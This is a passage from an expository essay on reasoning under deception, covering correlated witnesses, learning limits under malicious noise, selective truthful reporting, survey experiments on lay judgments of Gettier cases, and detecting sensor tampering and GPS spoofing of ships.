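Witnesses attended Soal's sessions, but they were checking sheets he had prepared. Additional witnesses are most useful when whatever misled the first would not also mislead the rest. *Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019) models this with a police investigation. There is a 10% chance that the suspect is a mob hitman. Two inspectors investigate separately, and if they are honest, each is right 95% of the time. There is also a 10% chance that both work for the mob, in which case they know the truth and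 always lie about it.

The next table gives the resulting probabilities. One row adds a third inspector, who is corrupt if and only if the other two are, and two rows add an independent expert who is right 95% of the time.

| Reports | Suspect is the hitman | Inspectors are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One inspector says "hitman" | 40% | 42% |
| Both say "hitman" | 47% | 52% |
| Both say "hitman", and so does a third inspector | 46% | 54% |
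| Both say "hitman", and so does the expert | 94% | 6% |
| Both say "hitman", but the expert disagrees | 4% | 93% |
| Both inspectors say "not the hitman" | 1% | 1% |
| The two inspectors disagree | 10% | 0% |

If we were certain that the inspectors were honest, their agreement would make it 98% likely that the suspect was the hitman. A 10% suspicion that they are corrupt cuts that probability by more than half. Adding the third inspector then lowers it very slightly, while adding the expert, who is no more accurate than an honest inspector, raises it to 94%. The same applies to redundant sensors that share a wire.

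The expert's report also changes what we should think of the inspectors. Either guilt or corruption could explain why they said "hitman". Once the report makes guilt likely, there is less reason to suspect them of corruption. Psychologists call this "explaining away".

What the inspectors say matters as well as whether they agree. An honest inspector will usually say "not the hitman", because most suspects are innocent, whereas a corrupt one will say it only about a guilty suspect. So when both inspectors say it, they are much less likely to be corrupt than they were before they reported.

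Pilditch and colleagues put these problems to 180 people. When both inspectors said "not the hitman", only about one participant in ten recognised that corruption had become less likely, and the average estimate of its probability went up. When the inspectors disagreed, participants still gave corruption a probability of about 25% on average, though two people who know the truth and always lie can't contradict each other. That answer is a mistake given the instructions, but it might be sensible outside the experiment, where corrupt inspectors could stage a disagreement to look honest. Participants reasoned better once independent witnesses had reported.

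### Random and malicious errors in learning

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how to infer general rules from examples, gives exact limits for the two kinds of error. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs officer who wants to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, colleagues search every traveller and tell the officer who was smuggling. Sometimes they miss a stash, or catch an innocent person whose bag someone else used. Angluin and Laird show that if these errors are independent and each traveller's label is wrong with probability η, the officer can still learn a good rule as long as η is less than 1/2.

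The officer chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. The correct rule disagrees only when a label is wrong, which happens with probability η. A rule that misclassifies a proportion ε of travellers disagrees with probability η + ε(1 − 2η). If 30% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule will disagree with 30% of the examples in the long run, and a rule that misclassifies a tenth of travellers will disagree with 34%. The gap is small, but enough examples will reveal it. It disappears at η = 1/2, because the labels are then no better than coin tosses.

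If the officer has *N* rules to choose from and accepts a probability δ of ending up with a bad one, this many examples are enough:

2 ln(2*N*/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

Random errors in the labels make learning slower, but not impossible. With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, about 14,400 examples are enough when 30% of the labels are wrong, compared with about 110 when all of them are right.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replace the random errors with an adversary. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − β. Otherwise the adversary can substitute anything, knowing the true rule and everything the learner has done so far. For almost any learning problem, a learner who wants an error rate below ε then needs β to be less than:

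ε / (1 + ε)

An officer who wants to be right about 90% of smugglers and 90% of innocent travellers can tolerate malicious errors in at most about 9% of the examples.

The proof constructs two different truths that produce the same data. Suppose the officer knows that most smugglers carry black bags, but not whether the other 10% carry red bags or green ones. Innocent people carry whichever of those two colours the smugglers don't. The officer asks for 1,100 examples of smugglers, and the adversary replaces 100 of them. If the 10% carry red bags, the remaining genuine examples are 900 black bags and 100 red ones, and the adversary adds 100 green. If they carry green bags, the remaining genuine examples are 900 black and 100 green, and the adversary adds 100 red. The officer sees the same file in both cases, and the adversary can do the same with the examples of innocent travellers. The officer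 can only guess, and will misjudge 10% of smugglers if the guess is wrong. A file ten times as long wouldn't help, because it would have the same proportions. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds "irrespective to sample complexity", meaning regardless of the number of examples.

This is a limit for the worst case, and learners can cope with a lower rate of malicious error. Kearns and Li show that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples still works if β is less than ε/4, which is 2.5% for the officer. Random errors do not always average out either. If the officer sees only people labelled as smugglers, random errors in the labels are subject to the same limit of ε/(1 + ε).

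The errors that Kearns and Li call malicious need not be deliberate. They also have in mind hardware that occasionally mangles data unpredictably, and they assume the worst because they have no grounds for assuming anything better. But a broken machine is very unlikely to produce exactly the 100 bags that hide the truth, while an adversary would choose them.

In this model, chance still decides which examples the adversary can corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare it with "nasty" noise, where the adversary also chooses which examples to corrupt, like an intruder who fixes the light only on nights when the door is open. They find that the answer depends heavily on whether the learner has to cope with every possible distribution of examples or only one fixed distribution.

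### Learning from selected truths

A deceiver who can't falsify evidence may still be able to choose which evidence to show. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether the state of the world is Green or Blue, to choose the right reform. A bureaucrat who dislikes all reform sees two test results every period and must pass on exactly one, unaltered. Each result independently matches the true state with probability θ.

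Suppose θ is 3/5 and the bureaucrat knows the state. If the state is Green, both results are green in 36% of periods, both are blue in 16%, and they differ in the other 48%. If it is Blue, the first two percentages are swapped. The bureaucrat can choose which result to report only when they differ. If the bureaucrat reports the green result in about 29% of those periods when the state is Green, and in about 71% when it is Blue, half of all reports are green in either state. The politician then learns nothing about the state from any number of reports, even though every report is true.

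If θ is 4/5, this is impossible. In the Green state, both results are green in 64% of periods, so at least 64% of the reports must be green. In the Blue state, at least one result is green in only 36% of periods, so at most 36% of the reports can be green. The politician can therefore eventually tell the states apart, whatever the bureaucrat does. The threshold is θ² = 1 − θ², an accuracy of about 71%.

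In general, let *g* be the probability of a green result in the Green state and *b* its probability in the Blue state. Somebody who knows the state can keep the politician in the dark if and only if:

*g*² ≤ 2*b* − *b*²

The left side is the smallest share of reports that can be green in the Green state, and the right side is the largest share that can be green in the Blue state. Bird and Frug extend this to many other kinds of restricted reporting, including some in which the reporter can clean or fabricate data. They call the result the manipulation-proof law of large numbers. When it holds, the observer eventually learns the truth, whatever the reporter wants or knows. When it fails, a reporter can produce almost any pattern of long-run beliefs, as long as they average out to the observer's initial belief.

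The bureaucrat doesn't even need to know the state at the start. With θ at 3/5 and both states equally likely, the bureaucrat can pass on one of the two results at random for seven periods while privately learning from both. The bureaucrat then knows enough that the politician doesn't to block all further learning. Even if all seven results passed on were the same colour, the politician would be only about 94.5% sure, so a politician who must be 95% sure before acting will never act.

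The condition about averages protects only a politician who understands what the bureaucrat is doing. Suppose θ is 3/5, the state is Blue, and the politician naively assumes that the bureaucrat picks results at random. The bureaucrat can pass on a green result whenever at least one of the two results is green, which makes 64% of the reports green. The politician expects 60% in the Green state and 40% in the Blue state, and so becomes certain of Green, even though every report accurately copies a real test result. If the politician could toss a coin to decide which of the two results to see, the bureaucrat could not select the results, and the reports would lead the politician to the truth at any accuracy above one half.

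## Experiments on how people judge lucky and deceived believers

The state is Blue, so the politician who becomes certain of Green doesn't know that it is Green, and hardly anybody would dispute this. It is less obvious whether people who have never studied philosophy would say that someone whose belief is true by luck, such as Smith with his ten coins, knows it. Philosophers mostly relied on their own judgements about such cases until 2001, when some of them began to survey other people.

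### The stolen watch

An early survey asked American students about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob doesn't know that someone recently stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, another American car. Only 26% of the Western students said that Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car. Starmans and Friedman (2012), in *The folk conception of knowledge*, point out that this figure means little by itself, because the students who denied that Bob knows might have denied it even if Jill still had the Buick.

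Starmans and Friedman gave 144 people different versions of one story. Peter leaves a book and a watch on the coffee table in his locked apartment. While he is in the shower, a burglar steals the watch and leaves an identical one in its place. Some participants judged whether Peter "really knows" or "only thinks" that there is a watch on the table. Others answered the same question about the book, which the burglar hadn't touched. In a third group's version, the burglar leaves a dollar bill instead of a watch, which makes Peter's belief false.

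The table gives the results, together with those of two similar experiments. In one, Jane puts a $20 bill in the cash register of her bookshop, and while she makes coffee an employee swaps it for a newer one.

| Story | Said the character "really knows" |
|---|---|
| Peter's book, which the burglar leaves alone | 88% |
| Peter's watch, swapped for an identical one | 72% |
| Peter's watch, replaced by a dollar bill | 11% |
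| Katie's pen, which a burglar swaps for an identical one | 72% |
| Katie's pen, which one burglar takes while another absent-mindedly leaves an identical one | 69% |
| Katie's pen, which one burglar takes while another leaves a bandana | 14% |
| Jane's $20 bill, when she locks the register and is away for a few minutes | 70% |
| Jane's $20 bill, when she leaves the register open and is away for half an hour | 25% |

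Most people said Peter knows there is a watch on the table, though he is right only because the burglar left another one. They rarely said he knows something when it was false, so they weren't using "knows" to mean "is sure". Jane's case suggests that they also expect a person to have good grounds. Starmans and Friedman conclude that the public's idea of knowledge is roughly justified true belief, the definition that Gettier's cases persuaded most philosophers to abandon. But Jane's case also fits other definitions. When she leaves a cash register open for half an hour, she has weaker grounds for thinking the money is still there, but she could also more easily be wrong, so people may have been responding to whether her belief was safe.

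People may credit Peter with knowledge of the watch less readily than with knowledge of the book. The gap between 88% and 72% could be due to chance, but a comparison of groups of about fifty can easily miss a real difference. When Starmans and Friedman also took account of how confident people were in their answers, the gap was just barely statistically significant. The 69% for Katie and the two burglars may be a little high. Turri repeated that experiment in *A conspicuous art* and got 57%. Across the repeat and two slightly altered versions, 56% of 79 people said that Katie knows.

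### Apparent and authentic evidence

Peter saw a real watch on the table before the burglar arrived, but in many of the philosophers' cases something is wrong with the evidence from the start. Starmans and Friedman tested whether this matters with a story about Corey, who reads the date 1936 on a quarter and drops it into his piggy bank. His roommate shakes the quarter out and takes it to pay for the bus. Corey doesn't know that another 1936 quarter has been in the piggy bank all along, so he is still right that it contains one. In one version, the quarter he put in really was from 1936, and in the other it was from 1938 and the date had partly rubbed off.

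In a second story, Julie puts a container of yogurt in her fridge. A neighbour picks her lock and swaps it for another container of yogurt. The container she bought held either yogurt or, because of a factory mix-up, sour cream.

Starmans and Friedman call the evidence "authentic" when the first coin or container is what it seems to be, and "apparent" when it isn't. Each of 43 people read one story of each kind. With authentic evidence, 67% said the character knows, compared with 30% with apparent evidence. The difference was larger for the first story each person read, at 76% compared with 14%.

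As a rough test, evidence is apparent if the person would not have formed the belief had they known the truth about the evidence. Corey would not have believed that his quarter was from 1936 if he had known that the date was damaged. Starmans and Friedman give another example, of someone who reads the right time from a broken clock. Ibbieta's statement to the officers would also count as apparent evidence, since they would not have relied on it if they had known he was lying.

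One explanation is that people do count luck against knowledge, but look for it only when somebody forms a belief. If Corey has misread the date, he needs luck from the start, because his belief is true only if the piggy bank happens to contain another quarter from 1936. Peter needs no luck when he puts down his watch, and people may not reconsider his belief after the burglar has come. Starmans and Friedman doubt this explanation, because most participants still credited Peter and Katie with knowledge after answering questions about who had put the object there and why the character believed it was there.

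Some people may also have answered "really knows" because they were thinking of the moment Peter left the room, when he did know that there was a watch on the table. But when Turri specified that the question was about Katie as she finished her shower, 65% still said that she knew there was a pen on the table.

### Asking twice

Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 208 Canadian students a series of short stories, including four versions of one about Emma, who tries on a necklace in a jeweller's shop and believes that the stone is a diamond:

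- In the ordinary version, the stone is a diamond and nothing is amiss.
- In the lucky version, a dishonest employee has replaced almost all the diamonds on the tray with fakes, but Emma has picked a real one.
- In the false version, the employee has replaced them all.
- In a version that Nagel and colleagues call "skeptical pressure", nothing is wrong in the shop, but the story mentions that Emma could not tell a diamond from a fake by looking at it or touching it.

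Other stories followed the same pattern. In one, a co-worker named Victor shows Luke photographs from a holiday in Las Vegas, so Luke believes that one of his co-workers has been there. Victor stayed at home and faked the pictures, but another co-worker, Monica, has secretly been to Las Vegas.

Participants first said whether Emma knows "whether or not" the stone is a diamond. Those who said yes then chose between saying that she knows it is a diamond and saying that she feels as if she knows but doesn't actually know. Nagel and colleagues added this step because people sometimes use "know" loosely, as when somebody says that John knew his team would win, even though it lost. They also asked participants to rate how justified the belief was on a scale from 1 to 7.

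| Type of story | Said "yes" at first | Still said "knows" after the second question | Average rating for justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true belief | 86% | 75% | 6.45 |
| Skeptical pressure | 67% | 41% | 5.97 |
| True by luck | 59% | 35% | 6.08 |
| False belief | 32% | 14% | 5.65 |

Starmans and Friedman objected that the method of questioning pushed people towards denying knowledge. The first column suggests that the second question explains much of the disagreement. At first, 59% of participants credited the lucky believer with knowledge, which is close to what Turri found for Katie's pen. A question that offers "doesn't actually know" as an option might well make people doubt their first answer. But 32% also said at first that someone with a false belief knew, which suggests that they were using the word loosely. The second question removed more than half of those answers,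 but only about an eighth of the "knows" answers in the ordinary stories, so it did not simply push everyone towards "no".

People's answers depend on how the question is worded. In the story about Jill's car, 29% of participants in one experiment credited Bob with knowledge when they had to choose between "really knows" and "only believes", compared with 42% when the choice was between "knows" and "does not know".

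The two teams also disagreed about what "authentic" means. Nagel and colleagues had taken it to describe evidence that doesn't lead to a false belief. By that standard, Emma's evidence is authentic even when fakes surround her diamond. Starmans and Friedman replied that they meant something stronger. Nagel, Mar and San Juan answer in *Authentic Gettier Cases* (2013) that the stronger definition is nearly circular. If authentic evidence guarantees that a belief is true when someone forms it, anyone who has such evidence already has knowledge, so saying that people require authentic evidence for knowledge would tell us very little.

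Despite that objection, people may still credit someone with knowledge in cases like Peter's, where the person knew something at first and the world then changed and changed back. The story of Jill's car tests this claim, because Bob presumably did know what she drove until the thief took the Buick. In the Canadian experiment, 59% of participants denied that he still knew. With Peter and Katie, though, most people said the opposite. Having once known is apparently not enough, so something else about the stories must matter.

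The "skeptical pressure" stories pose a more serious problem for both sides. Nothing goes wrong in them and the character isn't unusually lucky, yet only 41% of participants ended up saying that the character knows, close to the 35% for lucky believers. Merely reminding people that Emma can't recognise a fake lowered that percentage nearly as much as surrounding her with fakes. So people who deny that a lucky believer knows may be responding to the thought of an error rather than to the luck. Testing this would require a control story that mentions the same possible errors but in which none of them comes close to happening.

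### Different kinds of luck

Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, tested which details of the stories matter. In their largest experiment, 813 people read about Emma, who buys a stone from a diamond display and puts it in her pocket. By the time she leaves the shop, a thief may have taken it and another diamond may have ended up in the same pocket. Participants judged whether Emma knows, as she leaves, that she has a diamond in her pocket.

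| What happens | Said that Emma knows |
|---|---|
| She buys a diamond, and nothing else happens | 90% |
| She buys a diamond, and a thief tries to take it but fails | 83% |
| She buys a diamond, a thief takes it, and somebody slips another into her pocket | 55% |
| She buys a diamond, a thief takes it, but her grandmother long ago sewed one into the pocket | 39% |
| She buys a fake, a thief takes it, and somebody slips a diamond into her pocket | 38% |
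| She buys a fake, a thief takes it, but her grandmother long ago sewed a diamond into the pocket | 19% |
| She buys a fake, and nothing else happens | 12% |

Philosophers have at some time counted every row except the top and bottom ones as Gettier cases, yet the share of people who say that Emma knows ranges from 83% down to 19%. Two features explain most of the differences among the four stories in which the thief succeeds. The share is 17 to 20 percentage points higher when the diamond originally bought was real. It is another 16 to 19 points higher when the replacement arrives in much the same way as the original than when it has been in the lining for years.

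This helps to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Peter and Katie start with the real thing and get an identical replacement, which is the kind of theft story most favourable to a lucky believer. Even in this version, the share of people who credit Emma with knowledge drops from 90% to 55%, which confirms that the difference Starmans and Friedman couldn't establish with Peter's watch is real. A person who reads a stopped clock, or an officer who believes Ibbieta, never has the real thing, so most people would probably deny that they know.

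*Gettier Cases*, by Blouw, Buckwalter and Turri, proposes that philosophers abandon the label "Gettier case" and use more specific terms. This seems right for anyone trying to predict what people will say, because the label covers cases with results as far apart as 83% and 19%.

People's judgments depend on what they attend to in a story as well as on its facts. Turri told 52 people about Robert, who displays an 1804 silver dollar in his library and tells his guests that there is one in there. The story came in three stages, and after each one participants had to say whether there was an 1804 silver dollar in the library. In the second stage a thief took the coin, so the sensible answer was no. In the third, participants learned that a builder had dropped another one into the mortar of the fireplace two centuries earlier. At the end, 89% said that Robert only thinks he knows. In a control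 version, where the coin fell onto the rug instead of being stolen, 84% said that he really knows.

Turri argues that the stages help ordinary people notice what philosophers notice. Some of the effect must come from the story itself, though, because the coin lost in the mortar resembles the diamond in the lining, and that diamond lowered Emma's figure to 39% without any stages. The stages may also do more than direct attention. By the end, participants have already answered that there was no such coin in the library, so they may find it hard to say that Robert knew something they had just denied.

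### Lookalikes

Henry, who sees the only real barn among fakes, differs from Emma after the theft because the barn he sees makes his belief true. Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw tested a similar case with Darrel, an ecologist who spots a red speckled ground squirrel through his binoculars in an area recently invaded by prairie dogs with the same markings. In this version, 67% of participants said he knows a squirrel is there, compared with 81% in a version without prairie dogs and 16% in one where he was looking at a prairie dog. With 135 participants in all, the difference between 81% and 67% was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that a threat that comes to nothing doesn't significantly affect whether people attribute knowledge.

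Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment with 4,724 people in 19 parts of the world, using Darrel's story and two others. This time, the odds that people would attribute knowledge were 1.86 times as high in the ordinary cases as in the lucky ones. At that ratio, if 81% of people say that someone knows in an ordinary case, about 70% would say so in a lucky one.

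The two studies therefore found much more similar effect sizes than their conclusions suggest. Hall and colleagues also report that Darrel's story had the smallest effect of the three, similar in size to the original result. People are somewhat less willing to say that Henry's counterparts know, but surveys will not resolve most of the disagreement about fake barns, since many people evidently hold each view.

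### Answers from different countries

The survey about Jill's car became famous because students from different backgrounds seemed to answer differently. Only 26% of the Western students said that Bob knows, but more than half of those with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds did. If the difference were real, philosophers who treated their own reaction as evidence about knowledge might only have been reporting how people in their own culture judge such cases.

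Later researchers could not reproduce the difference. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey describe a replication in which 85% of East Asian participants and 86% of Caucasian participants denied that the character knew. They also summarise large studies by Edouard Machery and colleagues, who found little variation between cultures when participants had to choose between "knows" and "only feels like she knows". Machery and colleagues suggest that denying knowledge to lucky believers may be part of a "core epistemology" that everyone shares.

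The same studies gave less uniform results when participants were asked simply whether the person knows. With that question, most participants attributed knowledge in one of the four cultures in one study, and in ten of 24 in another. Most of a group of Bedouins attributed knowledge even with the stricter wording, though the group had only 21 people. So it seems too early to call the judgement universal, but the original claim that East and West disagree about Bob now has very little support.

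Gonnerman and colleagues tested whether Americans and Indians differ in how much authentic evidence matters to them. They gave participants the stories about Julie's yogurt and Corey's coin, and a new one about James. James sees what looks like a dog on a hill, looks down at his phone, and texts a friend that there is a dog there. Meanwhile, what he saw runs into the woods, but a dog he hasn't seen is hidden behind the hill. In the version with authentic evidence, James saw a dog of a new breed. In the version with apparent evidence, he saw a robot.

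The next table shows how much more willing people were to say that someone knew something when the evidence was authentic. The differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Story | Participants | Americans | Indians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julie's yogurt | 215 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Corey's coin | 197 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| James's dog | 170 | −0.19 | 0.55 |

Authentic evidence made a clear difference for both nationalities in the yogurt story, only for Americans in the coin story, and only for Indians in the dog story. Where it made a difference, the difference remained after Gonnerman and colleagues controlled for whether participants thought the belief was justified. People therefore seem to care about authentic evidence for its own sake, not only because it gives someone better grounds for a belief.

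The evidence for a national difference is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between Americans and Indians was statistically significant only for the story about James's dog. Americans strongly denied that James knew in both versions of that story, which left little room for a robot to lower their ratings further. All participants read the stories in English, and some of the Indian participants in the first two experiments may have lived in the West for years. The results vary most from story to story. For example, people react differently to a quarter with a worn date and a tub of sour cream, though both are apparent evidence.

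### Whether people say that someone "sees"

Philosophers have been just as confident about Grice's cases, in which a person has an experience that matches a clock or a pillar but does not see it. Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke asked members of the public about similar cases. A substantial minority agreed that they would see the object in cases like the clock, where an expert produces the experience by stimulating the brain. Fewer agreed in cases like the pillar, where a mirror stands in the way.

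Grice's theory treats the two cases alike because the object doesn't cause the experience in either. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people's answers fit a simpler requirement, that nothing should block the view. It is also possible that some people use "see" to mean having an object in front of one's open eyes and a matching experience. They could use the word that way and still agree with Grice that the experience would stay the same if somebody took the clock away.

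### Judging by results

A belief must be true to count as knowledge, but whether it is justified is usually supposed to depend only on how the person arrived at it. That is why Agnes's belief about her counterfeit banknote seemed as justified as Ruth's about a genuine one.

The ratings that Nagel and colleagues collected suggest that people find it hard to ignore whether a belief is true when they judge whether it is justified. On the scale from 1 to 7, ordinary true beliefs scored 6.45 for justification and false ones 5.65. But the story of Emma's false belief mentions the dishonest employee and the ordinary story doesn't, which could explain part of that gap. The lucky version is a better match for the false one because it has the same employee and nearly the same tray, and differs mainly in that Emma's own stone is real. Lucky beliefs scored 6.08, so about half of the gap remains when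 both stories include the fraud. Nagel and colleagues did not test that remaining difference separately, so it is only suggestive.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by giving students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. They still rated the decision maker's thinking as better when the result was good, although those who were asked said that results shouldn't count.

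Results can be evidence of how well someone reasoned when we can't see the reasoning itself. If we don't know how Agnes checks her notes, a counterfeit in her till is some evidence that she doesn't check them. Had we watched her make every check, we would learn nothing more about her care from finding the counterfeit. Baron and Hershey's students were wrong to let the results affect their ratings because they could already see the reasoning they were rating. Someone choosing between two forecasters usually can't see their reasoning, and has to learn what they can from the forecasters' records.

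A short record is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and we meet one of them at random without knowing which. After one correct forecast, the odds are only 4 to 3 that we have met the better forecaster, and after one wrong forecast, they are 2 to 1 that we have met the worse one. If each makes ten independent forecasts, the worse forecaster will do at least as well as the better one about 22% of the time. With a hundred forecasts each, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

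The same arithmetic applies to honest witnesses, but not to a witness who behaves well until it is time to deceive, as the intruder did during the ten o'clock test. A hundred accurate reports from such a witness about small matters would be part of preparing the deception.

### Accidents and deceivers

Whether an accident or a deceiver produced a lucky belief matters little under any of the conditions for knowledge, but it might matter to ordinary people. The closest thing to a test is the story of Katie's pen, where 72% of participants credited her with knowledge when a burglar swapped the pen on purpose, and 69% did when a second burglar left his own by accident.

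This apparent lack of difference is limited evidence about accidents and deception, because Starmans and Friedman didn't design the experiment to compare them. They designed it to test whether it matters if the bad luck and the good luck have separate causes. Both stories contain a deliberate theft, only 39 people read one and 26 the other, and the burglar who swaps the pens isn't trying to deceive Katie about whether there is a pen on the table.

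Other comparisons are worse, such as the one between Corey's coin, whose date was worn by accident, and Victor's holiday photographs, which were a deception. The stories differ in many other ways, and the researchers asked different questions about them. Corey's story would be easy to adapt for a proper test. In one version, use would have worn the 8 in 1938 until it looked like a 6, and in the other a forger would have filed it down. What Corey saw and the other quarter at the bottom of the piggy bank would be the same in both. The experimenter would also need to ask separately whether Corey knows, whether his belief is justified and who is to blame, because people who are angry with the forger might otherwise express that anger in their answer to whichever question they are asked.

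### From the word to the thing

These experiments measure how people use the word "knows". Whether the results are also evidence about knowledge depends partly on what knowledge is. Sailors once called whales fish, and a survey of sailors would have shown how they used the word "fish" but not whether whales have gills. If knowledge has a nature that doesn't depend on how people use the word, and philosophers can discover it as zoologists did with whales, then the public could be wrong about Peter.

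Starmans and Friedman take seriously the possibility that there is no deeper fact about knowledge than how people attribute it. In that case, philosophers who insist that knowledge must exclude all luck have changed the concept by theorising about it. They also consider whether philosophers are better at spotting luck, whether training teaches philosophers to use the word "knowledge" differently, and whether people who disagree with the usual verdict drop out of philosophy. Turri's silver dollar experiment favours the idea that philosophers are better at spotting luck, since participants who went through the story in stages mostly agreed with them. But participants would also have agreed if the stages had led them to that answer.

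Surveys bear most directly on arguments that appeal to what everybody would say. A philosopher who rejects a definition of knowledge because it is "obvious" that Henry doesn't know there is a barn can't dismiss the 67% in Darrel's case as a few careless answers. Surveys can also show that judgements depend on things that shouldn't matter. Gonnerman and colleagues think this dependence threatens philosophers' methods more than a disagreement between majorities does. If people's answers change with the wording of the question or a mention that fakes exist, philosophers' answers may be changing for the same reasons, and philosophers have no established way of noticing.

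But we can't learn from a survey whether an observer is in a good position to find something out. Even if 72% of the public said that the guard knows the door is shut on a night when the intruder has rigged the light, the guard would still learn nothing about the door from the light.

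## Telling tampered readings from faulty ones in machines

The guard could install a second and a third light, but whether they would help depends on what goes wrong with them. Suppose three thermometers hang in a 20°C room. If one drifts to 23, the other two still show 20, and a reader who checks all three will suspect the odd one out. If a saboteur shifts all three up by 3 degrees, they all show 23, and the reader will trust them more than a single thermometer. If the saboteur shifts only two, the reader will suspect the one that is still correct.

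### How many bad sensors are too many

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, work out how many compromised sensors a system can tolerate. They ignore noise and assume that an attacker controls the same sensors throughout and can make them show anything. Under these assumptions, no method can guarantee recovering the truth if half or more of the sensors are compromised. Almost all systems of the kind they study can tolerate any smaller number, such as one bad sensor out of three or four, two out of five, or three out of seven.

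If half the thermometers in a room have been tampered with, their readings may not be enough to work out the true temperature. Suppose two of four thermometers read 20 and the other two read 23. Either the room is at 20 and somebody has shifted the second pair, or it is at 23 and somebody has shifted the first. Both explanations involve two compromised thermometers and produce the same four readings, so we cannot calculate which is right. The customs officer faced the same problem with the red and green bags.

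An attacker needs fewer compromised sensors to prevent a correction than to avoid detection. With three thermometers, a saboteur who controls two can make the reader blame the third, but the readings still disagree, so the reader knows something is wrong. To hide the attack, the saboteur must control all three. *Linear system security* (2017) gives the general rule that an attacker who needs at least δ sensors to avoid detection can prevent correction with δ/2, rounded up. In its example of a system with seven sensors and a δ of 5, three compromised sensors can prevent a correction and five can avoid detection.

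According to Fawzi and colleagues, the best method is to look for the smallest set of compromised sensors that could explain all the readings. This takes too long in large systems, so they also propose choosing the answer that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies. For thermometers in one room, that answer is the median. If the readings are 20, 20 and 23, and a saboteur changes the 23 to 500, the median stays at 20 while the average rises from 21 to 180.

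When an attacker may control most of the sensors, a sound method has to return more than one answer. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) keeps every state that enough sensors support. If up to two of three thermometers may be compromised, one thermometer is enough support, so readings of 20, 23 and 23 leave both 20 and 23 possible. Someone who has to act could then look for an action that is safe at either temperature.

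These limits depend on how many sensors are wrong, not on why. But two thermometers that drift independently will rarely reach the same wrong value, whereas a saboteur can easily make them match, so a majority vote protects better against faults than against tampering. It can still fail when the faults share a cause, since three thermometers above the same radiator will all read too high.

### Ships that jump together

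Ships can have a problem like that of the three shifted thermometers. A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, and somebody can "spoof" it by broadcasting stronger counterfeit signals. A second receiver on the same ship will usually pick up the same counterfeits and give the same position. Neither receiver is faulty, because each correctly calculates the position the signals imply.

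In May 2025 the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, where it remained for more than five weeks. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) attributes the accident to spoofing and shows the ship's false track beside its real one. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that several independent analyses agreed, but that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed the cause. EUNAVFOR ASPIDES, the European Union's naval mission in the area, recommended in its *Informational Message to the Shipping Industry* (2025) that mariners between Port Sudan and Jeddah consider traditional, non-electronic ways of finding their position. A bearing on a lighthouse is a better check than another receiver because it does not depend on satellites.

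Raymaker and colleagues looked for spoofing in the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They first flagged a position as a violation if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than 5 km from where the ship's earlier movement would have put it. An episode began only when at least 70% of the positions in a 30-minute window were violations.

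They then checked whether other ships in the area were behaving impossibly at the same time. If only one ship is affected, its transponder may be faulty, another ship may be using its identification number, or its crew may be broadcasting a false position on purpose. If many are affected, the likely cause is outside the ships. The search found 31 persistent hotspots, of which at least 22 showed strong evidence of spoofing. One of the hotspots, already active in January 2025, was where the *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea.

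Unlike agreement between thermometers, which was reassuring, agreement between ships is evidence of interference here, because we know independently of their receivers that ships can't cross land or travel at 100 knots. A careful spoofer could get around this check by moving each ship's reported position a little at a time and keeping it at sea.

The reported positions of many ships can jump at once without anyone trying to mislead the crews. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach in California reported GPS outages within an hour. According to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026), one container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots, and aircraft and ground stations also recorded anomalies. The local harbour safety committee's minutes list a GPS test as the likely cause. If so, the interference was deliberate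 and counts as tampering, but whoever caused it probably didn't care where the crews thought they were. A map of the jumps can show that the cause was outside the ships, but the test schedule is better evidence of its purpose.

### Fault or attack?

An operator who sees a strange reading may have to decide at once whether to send for a technician or the security team. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulated this decision for four oil wells with 15 instruments in total. In each 72-hour episode, the readings were either normal or affected by a fault, by heat or dust, or by an attack.

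One system uses a "digital twin", a computer model of the site that predicts how its readings should fit together. For example, the flows from the site's four wells must add up to the total flow. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, then uses the readings' departures from the model to estimate the probability of each cause.

| Cause | Episodes detected | Median time to alarm | Cause named correctly at the alarm | Cause named correctly six hours later |
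|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Heat or dust | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

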